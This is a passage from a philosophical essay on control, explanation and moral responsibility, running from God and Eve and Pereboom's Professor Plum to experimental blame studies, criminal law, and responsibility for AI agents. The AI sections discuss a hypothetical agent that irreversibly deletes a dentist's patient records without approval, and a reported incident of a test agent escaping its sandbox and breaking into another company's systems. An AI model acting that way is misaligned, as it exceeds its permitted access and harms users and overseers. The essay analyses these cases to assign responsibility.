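If Eve would give in to either animal, God's decision and the conditionals still fully explain why she sins, so Climenhaga and Rubio's premise implies that she isn't free. Yet by choosing between the animals, God doesn't control whether she sins. God could only have prevented her sin in some other way, such as sending no animal.

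An action can have a full explanation without anyone controlling it. Suppose there is no God, and a storm drives the serpent into the garden. If a conditional about what Eve would do was already settled and helps explain her sin, then the storm and the conditional fully explain it. On Climenhaga and Rubio's premise, she isn't free, even though no other agent has controlled her.

So whether Eve's action is fully explained bears on whether she is free, at least for libertarians, and God's part in the explanation bears on whether God controls her. If God's decree alone determines that she sins, God's part is the whole explanation. The God of Molinism also needs the conditionals about what Eve would freely do. But if they are convenient enough, God can get her to do the same things that a decree would have made her do.

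### When God's belief depends on Eve

Climenhaga and Rubio contrast Molinism with a view, for which they cite Philip Swenson, on which God's foreknowledge depends on what people do. On this view, God creates people and puts them in circumstances that influence their actions but don't determine them. Eve's sinning explains God's knowledge that she will sin. That knowledge entails that she sins, but it isn't prior to her sinning, so it doesn't explain it. Nothing else in their graph entails that she sins, so their argument doesn't apply to this view. But God can't use this knowledge to decide whether to create her or send the serpent, because that decision is prior to her sin.

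If God believes that Eve will sin because she will in fact sin, she seems to control what God believes. Her sinning rather than resisting explains why God believes that she will sin rather than resist. God's belief may also come long before her sin, so this would be the kind of backwards explanation that Jenkins and Nolan defended. Fry objected that such explanations fail when the later event doesn't occur, but that objection doesn't apply here, because God is never wrong.

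But Jenkins's account is about controlling actions, and believing something isn't obviously an action. When a driver runs a red light in front of a police officer, his running it explains why she believes he did. He could have given her a different belief by stopping. If this is control, it is very mild and doesn't make the officer any less free. Eve's control over God's belief would be similar.

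God might also act on the belief. Suppose that before Eve is born, God tells an angel that she will sin. Then her sin helps explain what God says, and the explanatory account implies that she unknowingly controls what God says. This is less strange than it sounds, because God decided to tell the angel the truth, much as the mime decided to copy the passer-by, and Eve controls only what that truth is.

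If the angel then warned Eve, and the warning influenced whether she sinned, her sin would influence itself. Climenhaga and Rubio rule out such loops. If they are right, God can tell the angel only if the news has no influence on whether Eve sins.

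## What control by another does to responsibility

Whether or not God controls Eve, the blame for her sin could lie with either of them, both or neither. The same is true of any controller and the agent they control. Jenkins doesn't discuss blame in *I Wanna Have Control*, but her account suggests a shortcut for assigning responsibility: if X's action explains why Y did something, then X is responsible for what Y did.

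The shortcut doesn't work, because a newborn's crying explains why its parents got up, and nobody holds the newborn responsible for that. A better argument needs more premises:

1. X did something that explains why Y did F rather than G.
2. X has the capacities that responsibility requires.
3. X knew, or should have known, that Y might do F as a result.
4. X had no excuse.
5. So X is responsible for Y's doing F.

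Only the first premise comes from the explanatory account. The newborn doesn't meet the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge someone responsible is, roughly, to credit them with certain powers and capacities and to think that their action arose in the right way from their use of those powers and capacities.

The third premise excludes the burglar who brought a thieving police officer into someone's house, and the mother who didn't know that her flinching kept her son on the low branches. The premise includes "should have known" because ignorance isn't always an excuse. Björnsson and Persson, in *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility* (2012), describe a police officer, Linda, who fails to notice a robbery. If it happened silently behind her back, she isn't responsible for the robber's success. If she missed it because she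 was listening to the dog-racing results while on patrol, she seems at least partly responsible.

The fourth premise is needed because controllers can have excuses too. Suppose a robber holds a gun to a bank manager's head and makes her tell a guard to open the vault. She knowingly controls what the guard does, but she has little or no responsibility for his opening the vault.

A person can also be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. A journalist may know that her article about a corrupt judge will lead someone to throw a brick through his window. Even if she is partly responsible for the damage, she may have been right to publish.

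The argument leaves open whether Y is also responsible. If a sergeant orders a recruit to shoot a prisoner and the recruit does, the sergeant is responsible for the killing, but it doesn't follow that the recruit isn't, because two people can both be fully responsible for one death. Whether the recruit is responsible depends on whether she has an excuse of her own, such as fear or ignorance, and on whether being under someone's control is itself an excuse.

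### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagined a man, Professor Plum, who is controlled by others but has none of the ordinary excuses. Neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's brain by radio. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his thoughts strongly selfish. These thoughts are bound to end in a decision to kill Ms. White, and he kills her.

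Plum isn't mistaken about anything and nobody has threatened him. Pereboom argues that he also meets the conditions for acting freely that compatibilists have proposed, which Mickelson (2017), in *The Manipulation Argument*, lists:

- His action fits his character.
- No irresistible desire drives him.
- He acts on desires that he wants to have.
- He can adjust what he does in response to reasons.
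- He can understand moral reasons and act on them.

Even so, many people feel that Plum isn't responsible. Pereboom then makes the manipulation less and less direct. In his second case, the neuroscientists create Plum and program him to be selfish much of the time, but don't interfere after that. In the third, strict training in childhood makes him selfish. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between these cases that could matter to responsibility, so he concludes that if the first Plum isn't responsible, neither is anyone whose actions are determined.

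In Climenhaga and Rubio's second version of the story, Plum finds out about the neuroscientists in advance. He badly wants White dead but is afraid of losing his nerve, so he leaves them a large sum of money and anonymous instructions to press the button. They press it, and he reasons, decides and kills as before. This time he does seem responsible.

The two killings may be alike down to the last neuron, but the order of explanation is different. In the first story, the neuroscientists' action explains everything Plum does that influences the killing. In the second, something Plum does explains their action:

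button → reasoning → killing

payment → button → reasoning → killing

On the explanatory account, the neuroscientists control the killing in both stories, but in the second story Plum also controls the neuroscientists. There, Plum and the neuroscientists control each other through different actions, as the two superpowers did.

Wanting White dead does not seem enough to make the second Plum responsible for her death. Suppose that he wants her dead and leaves the money, but nobody ever finds it, and the neuroscientists press the button for reasons of their own. We can blame him for trying to arrange a murder. But his payment no longer explains the killing, and he seems to be as much their victim as he was in the first story.

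Someone who acts under another's control can still be responsible for what they do if they are responsible for coming under that control. Drunk driving is a familiar parallel. Björnsson and Persson point out that we don't blame a driver who crashes because of a sudden brain hemorrhage, but we do blame one who crashes because drinking slowed her reflexes. Neither could have braked in time, but the second driver's crash resulted from her decision to drive after drinking.

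### Could the first Plum be responsible too?

Some compatibilists accept that Pereboom's cases are alike and conclude that Plum is responsible in all of them. They argue that if he acts in character, on desires he endorses, and can respond to moral reasons, it doesn't matter how he came to be that way. The philosopher Michael McKenna calls this the hard-line reply. He starts with the fourth case, where it isn't obvious that the ordinary man lacks responsibility, since that is what the two sides disagree about. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it isn't obvious that the Plum with the radio-controlled brain lacks it either.

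The hard line is less harsh than it sounds, because it doesn't excuse the neuroscientists. They meet all the premises above, so they are responsible for the killing whether or not Plum is.

Other philosophers think the manipulator makes a difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) discusses several views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects one's freedom and responsibility. On such a view, Plum could be responsible when ordinary causes shape him but not when neuroscientists control him. But suppose a radio signal from a thunderstorm happened to affect his brain exactly as the button does. He would seem no more responsible than when the neuroscientists press the button, although nobody controlled him. If that is right, Plum's excuse is that something outside him took over his reasoning, and control by another agent is only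 one way this can happen.

### What a person's motives explain

Björnsson and Persson offer a hypothesis that may explain why people disagree about Plum. It is a hypothesis about how people judge responsibility, not about what responsibility is. They suggest that people hold someone responsible for an outcome to the extent that they think some motive of that person's meets three conditions:

- Motives of that kind commonly help to explain outcomes of that kind.
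- Motives of that kind tend to respond in the right way when people are held responsible for such outcomes.
- In this case, the motive is a significant part of the explanation.

"Motive" here covers values, priorities, habits and a lack of concern as well as desires. Suppose Mr. Black is obsessed with people who like plaid vests, and stalks Mr. Green because he likes them. Mr. Green's taste explains the stalking, but the first condition excuses him because such tastes don't normally get people stalked. The second condition explains why phobias and compulsions reduce responsibility.

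An explanation is "significant" if it stands out against what people take for granted. When a smoke detector goes off, we say that smoke set it off and don't mention the battery, though the alarm needed both. Björnsson and Persson apply this to a bank clerk who hands money to robbers. If the robbers had threatened to dump rotten vegetables on her windshield, we would explain the bank's loss partly by her priorities. If they had threatened to kill her and some customers, we wouldn't, because almost anyone would have handed over the money. Her motives help to explain the loss in both cases, but in the second we take them for granted, as we do the battery.

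Control by another can therefore reduce responsibility just by making the controllee's own motives unremarkable, without removing them from the explanation. In another of Björnsson and Persson's cases, Sarah catches a thief, struggles to hold him and calls for help, and Catherine helps pin him down. People are likely to give Sarah more of the credit, partly because her action explains Catherine's. But if Sarah is a police officer doing her job and Catherine is a passer-by, the two may seem about equally responsible. Sarah's call still explains why Catherine helped, so people must be considering something besides the direction of explanation.

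The hypothesis predicts that people will disagree about Plum. Those who think about the button will find his selfishness unremarkable, since the button was bound to produce it, while those who imagine him deliberating will find it the most important part of the story. Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self* (2016), suggests that compatibilists and their opponents may be attending to different features of such cases, and notes that McKenna's strategy explicitly includes directing attention to certain features.

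One objection is that explanation may follow blame instead of leading to it. People tend to pick out whatever broke a rule as *the* explanation, so perhaps we first blame the police officer who was listening to the races and then say that her priorities explain the robbery. Björnsson and Persson reply that we can usually tell which motives will seem remarkable without first asking whom to blame. This reply is reasonable for the bank clerk but less convincing for cases where a motive is remarkable only because it is bad.

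Björnsson (2017), in *Explaining (Away) the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, uses a similar idea to give an account of responsibility, on which agents are responsible for something when their qualities explain it in the normal way. If he is right, control and responsibility depend on different explanations. X controls what Y does if X's *action* explains it, and Y is responsible for it if Y's *motives* explain it in the normal way. Both conditions can hold at once, so Y can be responsible for something that X controls.

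### Experiments on blame

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), tested whether a third party's intentions affect how much people blame the person who acts. In their first study, 78 adults read about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores, after which hungry industrial workers raided a village, stole food and killed people. The government caused the destruction to start the raid in one version and by accident in the other. In both versions, the workers faced the same shortage and knew nothing about the government's intentions.

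Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid. The workers' average blame rating fell from 5.32 to 4.35, and the government's rose from 5.05 to 6.27.

The second study, with 334 participants, kept the government's plan the same but varied which village the workers attacked. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they attacked the village the government had chosen and 4.27 when they attacked a different one. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but it is hard to explain unless people care whether the workers did what someone else meant them to do.

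Phillips and Shaw tested whether people blame a person less because they have only so much blame to give and assign most of it to the third party, such as the scheming government. They used four different stories, first with 189 people and then with 405. Whether participants thought the third party had *made* the person act accounted for much of the reduced blame, but how wrongly they thought the third party had acted did not. A last study of 300 people compared cases where a third party had created the shortage or a similar pressure on purpose with cases where it had not. Participants were no more likely to say that the pressure had caused the action when it was created on purpose, but their agreement that the third party had made the person act rose from 3.51 to 5.27.

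Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which aspect of manipulation reduces responsibility. They ran seven experiments with 480 people in each, using six stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan. Something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, a businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, and Cedric hits his head and dies. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings.

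In the first experiment, the businessman meant to kill Cedric in every version that included him, while other versions replaced him with a startled dog. His average responsibility rating was 5.74 when a pigeon had dropped a nut into the coffee, but 3.52 when a tourist had dropped in a pill that filled the businessman with the desire to kill. This result confirmed with new stories that manipulation reduces responsibility.

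The next three experiments found no significant effect on the second person's rating when the first factor was a human being rather than an animal or object, when the first person acted intentionally, or when the first person foresaw what the second would do. The last three experiments found effects. The table gives average ratings of the second person, across all six stories, when the second person meant to kill.

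| What changed, in the Manhattan story | Rating before the change | Rating after it |
|---|---|---|
| The tourist meant to make the businessman jump up, and didn't just foresee it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The tourist also meant Cedric to die | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The tourist used a mind-altering drug instead of a nut | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The drug had by far the largest effect, and only it brought the rating below 4, the middle of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo call what the drug does "bypassing" because it goes around the businessman's normal deliberation and ways of forming desires. They argue that this counts against Pereboom, because the manipulation that people think removes responsibility involves bypassing, whereas being determined by earlier events doesn't, so the first Plum and the ordinary man aren't alike.

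Pereboom could reply that the button doesn't bypass Plum's reasoning, because it works by making him reason. Murray and Lombrozo grant that an implanted desire isn't itself bypassed. But they think it will typically have to bypass the person's other, normal mental states to affect what the person does. Whether that is true of Plum depends on how much his old character still guides his actions once the button is pressed.

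They also found that the tourist's rating fell when the businessman meant to kill Cedric, even though the businessman acted later and couldn't have influenced the tourist. In the table's second experiment, for example, it fell from 5.74 to 5.13 when the tourist himself only foresaw the death. This makes the smaller effects harder to interpret, because part of what looks like an effect of control may come simply from adding a second person who wants the same result. Phillips and Shaw's result may partly reflect this too, since the government in their study changed the workers' surroundings and not their brains. The effect was clearly greater in the direction of control only when the first person bypassed the second person's mind.

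### Explanation, causation or intention?

These experiments show that a third party's intentions affect how much people blame someone. The government's destruction of the food stores both caused and explained the raid in each of Phillips and Shaw's two versions. If people based blame only on causation, or only on explanation, they should have blamed the workers equally in both versions.

Phillips and Shaw think intention matters because it changes people's causal judgments. But one of their measures combined the statements that the government *made* the workers attack, that it *caused* them to attack, and that they attacked *because of* the government. The last is about as close as ordinary English comes to Jenkins's "your actions explain the other guy's". Participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so we can't tell from the results whether they were thinking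 about causation or explanation.

In his experiment, Björnsson came closer to asking about explanation. He recruited 361 people and analyzed the answers of the 301 who passed two comprehension checks. They read a story by Chandra Sripada about Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination who plans to raise an orphan called Bill to kill Mrs. White. In one version, Dr. Z carries out the plan and Bill kills her. In the other, a different family adopts Bill, who comes to hate Mrs. White by chance and kills her.

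Participants rated their agreement that the killing was "ultimately explained by factors outside his control". The average was 4.9 out of 7 in the version where Dr. Z had raised Bill and 2.1 in the version where he hadn't. Their average rating of whether Bill had free will, was responsible and deserved punishment was 5.1 in the first version and 6.6 in the second. Sripada had argued that people excuse Bill because they think the killing doesn't reflect who he is deep down. Björnsson compared statistical models of the answers and concluded instead that people doubt the killing reflects the real Bill largely because they think outside factors ultimately explain it.

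This favors explanation, but not decisively. The statement mentions control as well as explanation, and people may have agreed with it because they had already decided to excuse Bill. The ratings also give compatibilists some support, because participants on average still held Bill responsible even when Dr. Z had raised him to be a killer.

A defender of the explanatory account can also say why intentions matter. Murray and Lombrozo observe that people who intend a result tend to get it even when circumstances change. Romeo will find a way around a wall that keeps him from Juliet, whereas iron filings will not find a way around whatever blocks them from a magnet. A government that wants a raid would presumably try something else if the first shortage didn't lead to one, so it has more control, if control depends on how reliably someone can get what they want from another person. And if the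 workers attack the wrong village, the government's plan explains why they raided a village but not why they raided that one. On this view, intention is a reason to think that the third party's action explains more, rather than a rival to explanation.

Martin and Cushman (2016) found that the acting person's own intentions don't fully explain how much people punish him either. Participants gave relatively more punishment to someone who chose to do the right thing and accidentally caused harm than to someone who was forced to do the same thing and caused the same harm. The person who chose had, if anything, better intentions, so participants seem to have punished him more because the harm came from his choice.

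Separating explanation from causation would require an experiment in which one agent's action explains another's without causing it, as when a director's signature makes it the case that her company leases a building.

### The nurse and the hired killer

Criminal law has long distinguished between two ways of getting someone else to do harm. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the mother as the murderer, as if she had given the poison herself, because the boy was what lawyers call an innocent agent.

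When someone hires a killer, the law treats the killer as the one who commits the murder and the client as a party to it, though the client may get the same sentence. The law assumes that a sane adult who knows what he is doing decides for himself how to act. In 2007 the House of Lords applied this assumption to a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The judges held that the supplier wasn't guilty of manslaughter, because the other man had freely chosen to inject himself.

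The explanatory account can't make this distinction alone. Suppose the nurse had given the baby the laudanum herself. The mother's lie would explain why she did it, just as the client's offer explains why the killer shoots. The mother and the client are both controllers who know what will happen. To find a difference, we have to ask what the *controllee's* motives explain, as Björnsson and Persson do. The nurse's motives explain why she gives the baby what she thinks is medicine, but not why she gives it poison. The killer's greed and indifference to human life explain why he accepts an offer that most people would refuse.

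This works well for people who have been deceived, but not for children. Suppose an adult sends a seven-year-old boy into a shop to steal a watch. The boy may know that this is stealing and want to do it anyway, so his motives explain the theft much as an adult thief's would. The law still treats him as innocent because of his age. To explain this, we need a condition about capacities, like the second premise in the argument above.

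English law accepts duress by threats as a defense to theft but not to murder. A gunman's threat may explain a killing just as well as it explains a theft, and many people would give in to it either way. The law excuses only the thief because it expects people to resist more when someone else's life is at stake, and we couldn't derive how much resistance to expect from any account of explanation.

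Entrapment occurs when an official induces a person to commit a crime they wouldn't otherwise have committed. Here too, a good explanation doesn't always excuse the person. Phillips and Shaw suggest that jurors may be more lenient if the police created the temptation on purpose. But in the United States, the entrapment defense is available only if the person who induced the crime was working for the government. If a friend had persuaded the defendant with the same words, the friend's actions would explain the crime equally well, but the defendant couldn't use this defense.

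Plum is harder to classify than any of these people. Like the hired killer, he is an adult who knows what he is doing. But the killer could have turned the money down for reasons of his own, whereas the neuroscientists, by pressing the button, determined what Plum's reasons would lead him to do. If that makes Plum an innocent agent, then the neuroscientists murdered White. If Plum paid them to press the button, he is also the client, and he can't use what they did on his instructions as an excuse.

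## Who is responsible for what an AI system does

The nurse with the laudanum, the boy in the watch shop and the hired killer are all human. People now also get things done through AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails or changing files. When an AI agent does harm, it might resemble the deceived nurse, the killer or just the bottle. Jenkins doesn't discuss AI in *I Wanna Have Control*, so applying the explanatory account to AI agents extends it beyond her own cases.

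### The deleted records

Suppose a company stores records for small businesses using an AI agent that another firm, the developer, trained. On Monday a manager at the storage company tells the agent to cut the cost of inactive accounts by a fifth before the weekend. One of these accounts belongs to a dentist who hasn't logged in for a year. On Wednesday the agent deletes all her patients' records, which she needs the next day.

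"Why did it do that?" can mean at least three different questions. One is why the agent was working on her records at all. The manager had asked it to cut the cost of inactive accounts. If he had asked about active accounts instead, it would have left her records alone.

The model could have met the manager's target by moving the records to a cheaper archive, but deleting them saved more. Suppose the developer had trained it on tasks scored by the amount saved, with no penalty for irreversible steps. Then the developer's scoring explains why the model deleted the records instead of archiving them.

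We can also ask why nothing stopped the agent. The storage company could have required a person to approve every permanent deletion. It had let the agent delete files without asking, because approvals were slow.

On the amended explanatory account, the manager controlled which accounts the agent worked on. The developer controlled whether the agent deleted or archived them, although the developer had never heard of the dentist. The company controlled whether the agent's attempt to delete something would succeed, which is more like the control of the father who watches his son eat with a spoon.

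These answers depend on the details. If the manager had written "get rid of the inactive accounts", his wording would explain much of the deletion too. It may be easier to find out what explains an action with an AI agent than with a recruit, because engineers can often restore the starting conditions, change one thing and run the agent again. Suppose the agent deletes the records in 80 of 100 runs with the original request, but in only 5 of 100 when the engineers add that the company wants to keep its customers. Then the omission helps to explain the deletion, and the manager had more control over it than he realized.

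Blame also depends on each party's capacities, knowledge and excuses, so these explanations alone don't determine who is to blame. The manager may reasonably have assumed that the agent would archive rather than delete. The developer has a poor excuse if it had seen the model delete files unnecessarily in its own tests. The company may be the most to blame, even though its actions explain neither the choice of accounts nor the preference for deletion, because it gave up an obvious precaution to save time.

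The same questions arise about a real incident from July 2026, described in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026). OpenAI was testing an agent on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The agent escaped from the test environment through an unknown vulnerability and, while looking for solutions to the benchmark, broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

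OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, which explains why it was hacking, even though nobody at OpenAI chose those actions one by one. OpenAI had also made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", since it was still pursuing the objective it started with. But OpenAI's choices don't explain why the agent attacked Hugging Face rather than some other company. To explain that, we have to mention what the agent was looking for.

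### Does the agent have goals of its own?

Jenkins's account is about one agent's control of another. AI companies call many of their products agents, but if that is only a label, the manager controls the system the way a driver controls a car.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers a way to decide. He argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
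- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It has causal control over its actions, which means that those states make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets them by asking what best explains its behavior. A goal makes the difference to an action if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and would act that way again with the same goal in similar circumstances. The goal of saving money makes the difference to the storage agent's deletion of the dentist's records if the agent would have left them alone without that goal and would delete similar records again with it. Describing the deletion as an enormous number of operations on binary digits would also be accurate, but it might not help anyone see what to change.

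List doesn't attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choices. With more complex systems, explanations that don't mention choices may be practically impossible. List treats a good explanation in terms of goals as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists of, so whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on how clever the person explaining it is. Similarly, the fact that gravity explains a lot is evidence that it exists. tsvibt treated explanation as a guide to control in much the same way.

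Another reason for doubt is that most AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm therefore argues that we should see them as collaborating with the people who start and supervise them, not as acting on their own. List replies that a system can make choices while it is working and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. The storage agent worked from Monday to Wednesday without further instructions, so it could count as acting on its own during those three days.

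Even if the agent did have the goal of saving money, the developer would have no less control, because the developer's scoring explains why the agent had that goal. The goal and the scoring can both explain what the agent did, just as the recruit's wish to stay out of trouble and the sergeant's call can both explain what the recruit did.

Having a goal doesn't make the agent responsible either. List thinks that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thinking, which great apes, for example, largely lack even if they have free will. On this view, the storage agent is most like the seven-year-old whom an adult sends to steal a watch. Its goals explain what it does, but someone else is responsible for it. The comparison isn't perfect, because many current AI systems can discuss the interests of a dentist's patients far better than a seven-year-old could, though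 this ability doesn't show that those interests affect what the systems delete.

### The responsibility gap

If the agent isn't responsible, and none of the people involved could have predicted what it would do, perhaps nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference paper on how people assign blame, Matthias argued that nobody can predict what such machines will do, even in principle, and that it is unjust to blame people for what they couldn't predict. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and thought we might have to do without them, whereas Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning systems.

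On the explanatory account, an action can be unpredictable and still be under someone's control. The developer's scoring explains the deletion even if nobody could have predicted it. But responsibility also requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen, and unpredictability makes that requirement harder to meet.

How much they should have known depends on how we describe what happened. Anyone who lets an agent delete files without approval can predict that it will sooner or later delete one that somebody needs, even if nobody could have predicted that it would delete this dentist's records on Wednesday. For many harms, that much foresight seems enough to make them responsible.

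Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps at all. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame anyone. Their argument against such cases is short:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
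3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

This is valid, but it is unlikely to reassure the dentist. She could stop claiming that blame is fitting and say instead that she has suffered a serious harm, that she would normally expect someone to be to blame for such a harm, and that nobody is. That position is coherent, and it is close to what worries people about learning machines.

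The rest of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's case is more persuasive. Sometimes nobody is to blame because the harm was an accident, as when the sun dazzles a careful, sober driver. In other cases someone is to blame indirectly. They distinguish the "operators" of an artificial agent, who contribute directly to what it does, from its "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous car has no operator, but it may crash because its engineers were negligent. People who look only for an operator will wrongly conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

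Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think the wrong comparison makes gaps seem more common than they are. Sparrow observes that a human who did what an autonomous weapon does might be charged with war crimes. They reply that if a system can't respond to moral reasons, we should compare it to a young child, and it doesn't trouble us that a young child isn't to blame. That seems right, although when a young child breaks a window, people tend to ask whether the parents were supervising.

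### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather discuss what they call control gaps. An agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap because drink has impaired this ability, which puts other people at unacceptable risk. The storage agent has one too, because it could delete the dentist's records but her need for them had no effect on what it did.

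"Control" here means an agent's control of its own actions, not another agent's control of it. An AI system can therefore obey perfectly and still have a control gap. Suppose the manager has a grudge against the dentist and tells the agent to delete her records, and it does. The manager has full control over the deletion, but an agent that destroys medical records on request poses an unacceptable risk to patients.

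Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think there is a duty to close control gaps, and that when a system isn't a moral agent, this duty falls on the enablers. They suggest several ways to close these gaps, including safety engineering and "meaningful human control".

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, state them as follows:

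- **Tracking:** the system's behavior varies systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. On Lewis's standard reading of counterfactuals, this usually requires the behavior to depend on the reason and not the reverse, so the definition usually avoids the problems of the counterfactual account of control. Suppose a lazy manager comes to want whatever his AI agent has already done. His reasons and its behavior match, but the agent isn't tracking his reasons, because it would have done the same if he had wanted something else.

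Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car might respond well to every reason to brake or change lanes while ignoring the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The storage agent had a similar fault, because it tracked the manager's wish to cut costs by the weekend but not his wish to keep his customers.

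Tracing may have failed as well. Perhaps the developer's engineers understood the model but didn't know what permissions the storage company had given it, while the manager knew the permissions but not the model's tendency to delete things. Then there may have been nobody who understood what the agent could do in that company.

Baum and colleagues describe a way of working that connects tracking, which concerns people's reasons, with Jenkins's account, which concerns their actions. A professor has an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she checks every reply, she might as well write the replies herself, but if she looks only at general patterns, she may miss a breach of confidence. They propose that she write down her rules and values in advance, say when the agent must ask her, and revise these instructions after inspecting what it has done. Writing the instructions is an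 action of hers that explains why the agent declines one invitation and forwards another. She therefore controls those choices on Jenkins's account too, by what tsvibt calls criterial delegation.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. This definition starts from what people want to achieve, whereas much of the literature on AI treats "loss of control" as people's failure to constrain an AI system. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry, so power over his crops isn't enough to get him what he wants.

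Control in this sense isn't a relation between a controller and someone controlled, so it is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. The dentist lost some control over her working day because she wanted to treat her patients on Thursday and couldn't, but the agent didn't gain any control over her that it could use. Chin and colleagues make the same point about humanity, which they think could lose control because of AI that merely disrupts things and is nowhere near superintelligent.

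This doesn't refute Jenkins, who was asking a different question. Her account also allows people to lose control over an AI system without the system gaining control over them. They lose control if their actions no longer explain what the system does, but the system controls them only if its actions explain what they do.

An AI agent and its manager can control each other in ordinary office work. Suppose the agent reports that archiving is expensive, the manager approves more deletions as a result, and the agent then deletes more files. The agent controls what the manager approves, and the manager controls what the agent deletes, much as a buyer and a seller influence each other's offers. At each step the influence goes in only one direction, but it would be misleading to say simply that the manager is in control.

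### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, the problem is usually that too many people are responsible, not that there is a responsibility gap.

Kiener uses "responsible" to mean answerable, which is weaker than being to blame. An answerable person owes others an explanation of what they did and why. Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would still wrong the parents if he shrugged and told them that the accident had nothing to do with him.

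In Kiener's version for AI, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when its sensors detect clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fits tires that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for clear weather, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, rather than half of it. Testers, regulators and interface designers may be answerable too. Someone whose faulty backup system played no part in the crash isn't answerable, even if it would have caused the crash had Dan's choice not done so. This last verdict agrees with the stricter version of the explanatory account, on which God doesn't control Cuthbert's purchase of the iguana.

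According to Kiener, an abundance of responsibility is itself a problem, because it is impractical to question everyone who contributed and unfair to pick out a few arbitrarily.

The deleted records suggest a way to reduce this problem. The dentist can ask the manager why the agent was working on inactive accounts, the developer why it preferred deletion, and the storage company why nobody had to approve the deletion, rather than asking everybody everything. Dividing the questions this way isn't arbitrary if it depends on whose actions explain what. She would still have a lot of people to question, and this doesn't determine who should pay.

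Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could object that the dentist wants somebody to blame, and that an explanation from a blameless engineer is a poor substitute. Kiener replies that if everyone involved had to answer for their part, it is unclear what further need blame would serve, unless the answers revealed a fault. This is plausible when the harm was bad luck. But people may want to know in advance that a developer will suffer for being careless, and merely having to explain itself might not worry the developer much.

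### How people assign responsibility

Many rules about AI rely on a human to oversee the system. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments on whether the form of oversight affects whom people hold responsible. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassifies a patient, who dies as a result. They rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

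The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the nurse must authorize the system's decisions. With a human "on the loop", she intervenes only when necessary. With the human "out of the loop", nobody controls the system once it is running.

Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same whether the nurse was in the loop, on it, or out of it. Ratings of the nurse were very similar when she was in the loop and on it, but differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations when she was out of it. Ratings of the IT staff and the board followed the same pattern, with differences of more than 0.73 standard deviations.

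The small effect of being in the loop rather than on it is surprising, because regulators and scholars treat the difference as important. On the amended account, a nurse in the loop uses her control when she approves a decision, while a nurse on the loop may have control without using it. Participants seem to have cared mostly about whether the nurse had control at all. They may have reasoned that failing to step in is as bad as approving.

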